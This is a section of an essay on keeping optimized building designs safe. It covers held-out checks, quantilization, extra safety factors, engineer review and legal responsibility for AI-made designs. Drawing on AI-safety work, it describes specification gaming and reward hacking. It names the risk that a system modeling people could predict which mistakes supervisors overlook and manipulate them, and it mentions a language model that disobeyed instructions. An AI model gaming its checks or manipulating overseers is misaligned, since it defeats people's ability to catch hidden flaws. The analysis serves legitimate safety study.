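### Held-out checks

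A held-out check is the most direct test of whether a design does more than pass the checks it was fitted to. It needs no human model. People choose the check, and a solver or laboratory runs it.

The check's usefulness depends on what happens after it rejects a design. Suppose it catches 90% of weak designs and never rejects a sound one. In the extreme case with 1,000 candidates, the cheapest design is almost certainly weak. If the program submits only that design, the check rejects it in about 90% of projects, and an engineer learns that something is wrong. In about 10% of projects, a weak design gets through.

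Now suppose the program responds to each rejection by submitting the next cheapest design. The 1,000 candidates include about ten weak ones, each with a 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

The program is searching for designs that pass the check, so the check is no longer held out. It has become another clause of the code, which now misses 1 design in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100. Celotex did something similar when it changed its test wall after a failure and tested it again.

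Kumar and Garrabrant recognize that even when an AI has no human model, people who reject a bad design usually adjust the system and run it again, and after enough rounds they may be left with a system whose mistakes they can't see. They think this pressure is weaker than optimization inside the system because it acts less often. That is probably true when engineers debug a program by hand, but it would not be true of an automated pipeline that reran the final test overnight until something passed.

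After a rejection, engineers should find out why the design failed, correct the cause for all future designs, and test the result with a check they have not used yet. Unused checks are limited, and they should use a different model of the building from the design program's.

### Keeping to ordinary designs

If a code is reliable mainly for ordinary designs, a program could keep to those, most simply by having its choices restricted. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines an engineer who uses a machine-learning tool to predict the forces in steel connections. The engineer uses it only for common grades of steel, standard connections with an established record, and two familiar kinds of frame. These limits come from human judgment outside the tool, and the tool needs no human model to stay within them.

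Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more flexible method called *quantilization* in a paper for a 2016 conference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random. A building-design program with a *q* of 0.1 would take the designs engineers ordinarily produce for a site, keep the cheapest tenth, and choose one at random.

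Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property formally. If engineers choose a design *a* with probability *D*(*a*), the program chooses it with probability

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

The program discards most designs and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. If the designs it keeps had a combined probability of *q*, each becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely. The same limit applies to any group of designs, including those with a weakness nobody knows about. If 1% of ordinary designs have such a weakness, a program with a *q* of 0.1 chooses one of them at most 10% of the time.

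Suppose a program chooses from 100 ordinary designs, each with an independent 1% chance of being weak, and any weak designs are always the cheapest. Taking the cheapest gives a 63% chance of a weak design, while picking at random from the cheapest ten gives 10%. The random pick loses little of the saving, since on average it is still among the cheapest 5% or so. If weakness is unrelated to cost, the chance is 1% either way.

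A tenfold increase is still large for a building. If the failure probability behind a β of 3.0 rose tenfold, β would fall to about 2.2. With a *q* of 0.01, the limit on the chance of a weak design would be 100%, so it would give no protection.

Carey also gives a way to choose *q*. If *k* is the average hidden loss from an ordinary design, the average hidden loss from a quantilized one is at most *k*/*q*, as long as the features left out of the goal can only make a design worse. Suppose 1% of ordinary designs need a £2 million repair that nobody foresaw, so *k* is £20,000. With a *q* of 0.1, the average hidden loss could rise to £200,000. Designs from the cheapest tenth would then have to cost at least £180,000 less than the average design for the saving to be sure to cover the extra hidden loss. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other method does better under this kind of limit on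 harm.

The guarantee disappears if features left out of the goal can also make a design better without limit. Carey tested the method on three games, each with a misleading score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program that maximized the score made the robot fall over. Quantilizing programs, trained on people's best-scoring attempts, did better than the maximizing program in all three games. But a quantilizing program clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the hopping game, and quantilizing did somewhat worse in the other two.

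Repeated choices are a more serious problem for buildings. Suppose a building is weak only if its beams and its columns are both among the slimmest tenth. If engineers choose the two independently, 1% of ordinary buildings are weak. Now suppose the slimmest members are also the cheapest, and a program quantilizes the beams and then the columns with a *q* of 0.1. Every building it designs will be weak. To keep the risk at or below 10%, the program has to quantilize the building as a whole. MIRI reports a related result, that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

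Whether quantilization needs a human model depends on where the ordinary designs come from. A library of approved drawings is only a record of human judgment, and the program can sample from it like any other data. But no library has a hundred designs for the same awkward site, so the program would probably have to learn to predict what an engineer would draw there. Kumar and Garrabrant count imitations of human behavior as human models, though a model of how engineers size beams is much narrower than a model of what would win an inspector's approval. Training a quantilizer is also a practical obstacle. In a comment on a Forethought article about risk-averse AI, the article's author calls it an open problem.

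Language-model developers more often penalize a model for moving away from its earlier behavior. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, while a weak one lets it exploit flaws in the score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies caution when selecting the best of many answers, and proves that this helps in a simplified setting.

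These methods assume that unusual means dangerous. *MONA* (2025) objects that an action's distance from familiar behavior has no direct connection to how dangerous it is. The change from welded to bolted joints at Citicorp Center greatly weakened the joints, but it would hardly register in a comparison of the tower's shape and member sizes. Conversely, a dome of an entirely new shape might be safe. Limits like Naser's avoid part of this problem because an engineer can choose them with particular dangers in mind.

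### Extra factors for new tools

A code committee could instead require more strength in designs from a new kind of tool, and it would not need a human model to do so. Teichgräber and colleagues suggest a similar requirement for designers who replace the standard wind model. Naser's imagined engineer also adds safety factors for unusual loads where the tool has little training data.

An extra safety factor helps if the hidden weakness is moderate. Suppose a code gives an overall safety factor of 2. A design with only 70% of its calculated strength has a real factor of 1.4, and an extra factor of 1.2 raises that to 1.68. A design with only 40% has a real factor of 0.8, and the extra factor raises that to 0.96, so the building still fails under its nominal load.

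The extra factor also leaves the ranking of designs by cost mostly unchanged. If weak designs were the cheapest before, they will usually still be the cheapest when every design needs 20% more strength. The program will choose a stronger version of the same weak design, and owners of sound buildings will pay for steel they don't need.

An extra factor could be more useful if committees calibrated it on the program's own designs. They would take a sample of these designs, analyze each one with a more detailed model, and set the factor so that they reach the target reliability. The selection argument would then be weaker, because the sample would come from the designs the program selects. But the sample would be out of date as soon as someone improved the program, and the detailed model could have gaps of its own.

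### Review by a licensed engineer

In the worked case, every weak design complies with the code, so an engineer who only repeats the code checks will find none of them. Review helps only if the engineer looks for something the code leaves out, as LeMessurier did when he rechecked his finished tower.

Such a review depends on human judgment outside the system, and the lack of a human model is most useful here. A program that has no model of reviewers can't shape its drawings to suit them, so an odd connection will look odd. A program trained on engineers' approval might learn to produce drawings that look conventional, even where an unconventional look would have alerted someone to a problem.

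In the United States, NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires engineers to take part in the work from conception to completion. Reviewing drawings "after preparation without involvement in the design and development process" does not qualify. NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies this to an invented case. An environmental engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draw up changes to groundwater infrastructure and gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The ethics board faulted the engineer for failing to control the tool and its output before sealing the plans, but did not object to the tool itself.

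In that case a client could see the omissions. An engineer has more difficulty staying in control of a program that compares thousands of designs and presents one. The engineer can take part by setting the limits of the search, choosing the held-out checks and asking why the program rejected more conventional designs. An engineer who receives only the winning design has much less information for judging it.

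### Who is responsible for a machine-made design

In the United States, the engineer who seals a design is responsible for it, whatever software produced it. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other and concludes that the existing rules are adequate. ASCE (2024) says AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgment. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) makes the same point about responsibility to engineering firms.

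North Carolina's licensing board goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This is easy enough for one beam. For an optimized building, an engineer could use ordinary software to confirm that the design complies, but could hardly arrive at the same design by hand. The guidelines don't specify which of these counts as reproducing the output, and the requirement would rule out large searches only if engineers had to arrive at the design by hand.

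Other boards are still deciding what to do. In January 2026 the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors shared a national position statement with its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*, noting that Idaho had not adopted it into law. According to NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer*, an NSPE working group is examining how AI affects engineers' obligations and how engineers can use AI, including AI agents.

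An engineer's legal responsibility may depend on their records. Naser compares two engineers who use machine learning to design identical steel connections. One checks the results by hand, records every decision to overrule the tool, and explains the design well enough for another engineer to reproduce it. A court would probably ask whether this engineer was negligent, meaning less careful than a competent colleague. The other copies connections from a vendor's website and spot-checks a few. A claimant could argue that this engineer delivered a defective product, and the law can hold even a careful person liable for one. The vendor might become a defendant too, although its contract probably limits what it owes the engineer.

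These are thought experiments, and a court might decide differently. They do show that signing whatever the software produces could increase an engineer's liability. NSPE would also hold anyone who designs or deploys AI with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers.

Opinion is more divided on whether to tell the client. NSPE's ethics board found no general duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract requires it, though it favors openness when AI does a substantial part of the work. Naser argues that the information is material because an owner or a building official might reasonably decide differently if they knew about the tool and its limits. Naser's view seems better for a design chosen by a large search, because a building official who knows that a program picked the cheapest of thousands of designs has a good reason to ask for a check that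 the program did not use in its search.

Legal responsibility gives engineers a strong reason to look for hidden weaknesses, but it doesn't help them find any. It also works slowly, since a weakness may stay hidden for decades and the engineer may have retired by then.

### Systems that understand the purpose of a code

All these remedies assume a design program that can't take the code's purpose into account. A system that could might need fewer of them. It could reject a cladding panel with a core of solid fuel, even if the panel's surface met the code, because the rule about surfaces exists to stop fire from spreading. It could also apply requirements that a simple program can't, such as the duty to make walls "adequately" resistant to fire.

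Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that people turn to less explicit instructions because explicit ones leave things out, and that nobody knows how to automate the step from a vague task to a correct specification without modeling humans. Leaving out human models also limits supervision, because if people correct how a system reasons, and not just its results, the system will learn something about them.

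But they see several risks in a system that understands people well. It could more easily predict which mistakes its supervisors will overlook, and more easily manipulate those supervisors. If it cared about human values, outsiders could threaten those values to extort it. A detailed simulation of a person might even suffer. They also mention that a system built to predict people could develop parts with goals of their own, though they think human modeling adds only a little to that risk. They do not regard their arguments as decisive.

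The loss of an independent audit is the most relevant of these risks for a program that designs buildings. The more speculative ones matter mainly for AI that models people in great depth. A system can also understand without obeying, as the language model that kept its gold rings did.

Many AI design agents contain some kind of human model because they use language models trained on human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in an artificial environment to be much less likely to develop human models. Structural design suits such training better than most work does, since a solver can grade a design without any human opinion.

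Engineers could therefore have a language model read the code, its commentary and old accident reports, and suggest checks that the code lacks. The engineers would decide which to adopt. A search program that doesn't model people would then optimize the building against the adopted checks, and neither program would have access to the final tests. Kumar and Garrabrant propose a stricter rule, that only people, or systems that don't model people, should turn the task into a specification. That seems stricter than necessary for buildings, since an engineer can judge a proposed limit on beam depth on its merits, even if a language model proposed it. A bad check could still rule out sound designs until the cheapest one left was weak, so the engineer should also look at which designs each new check rejects.
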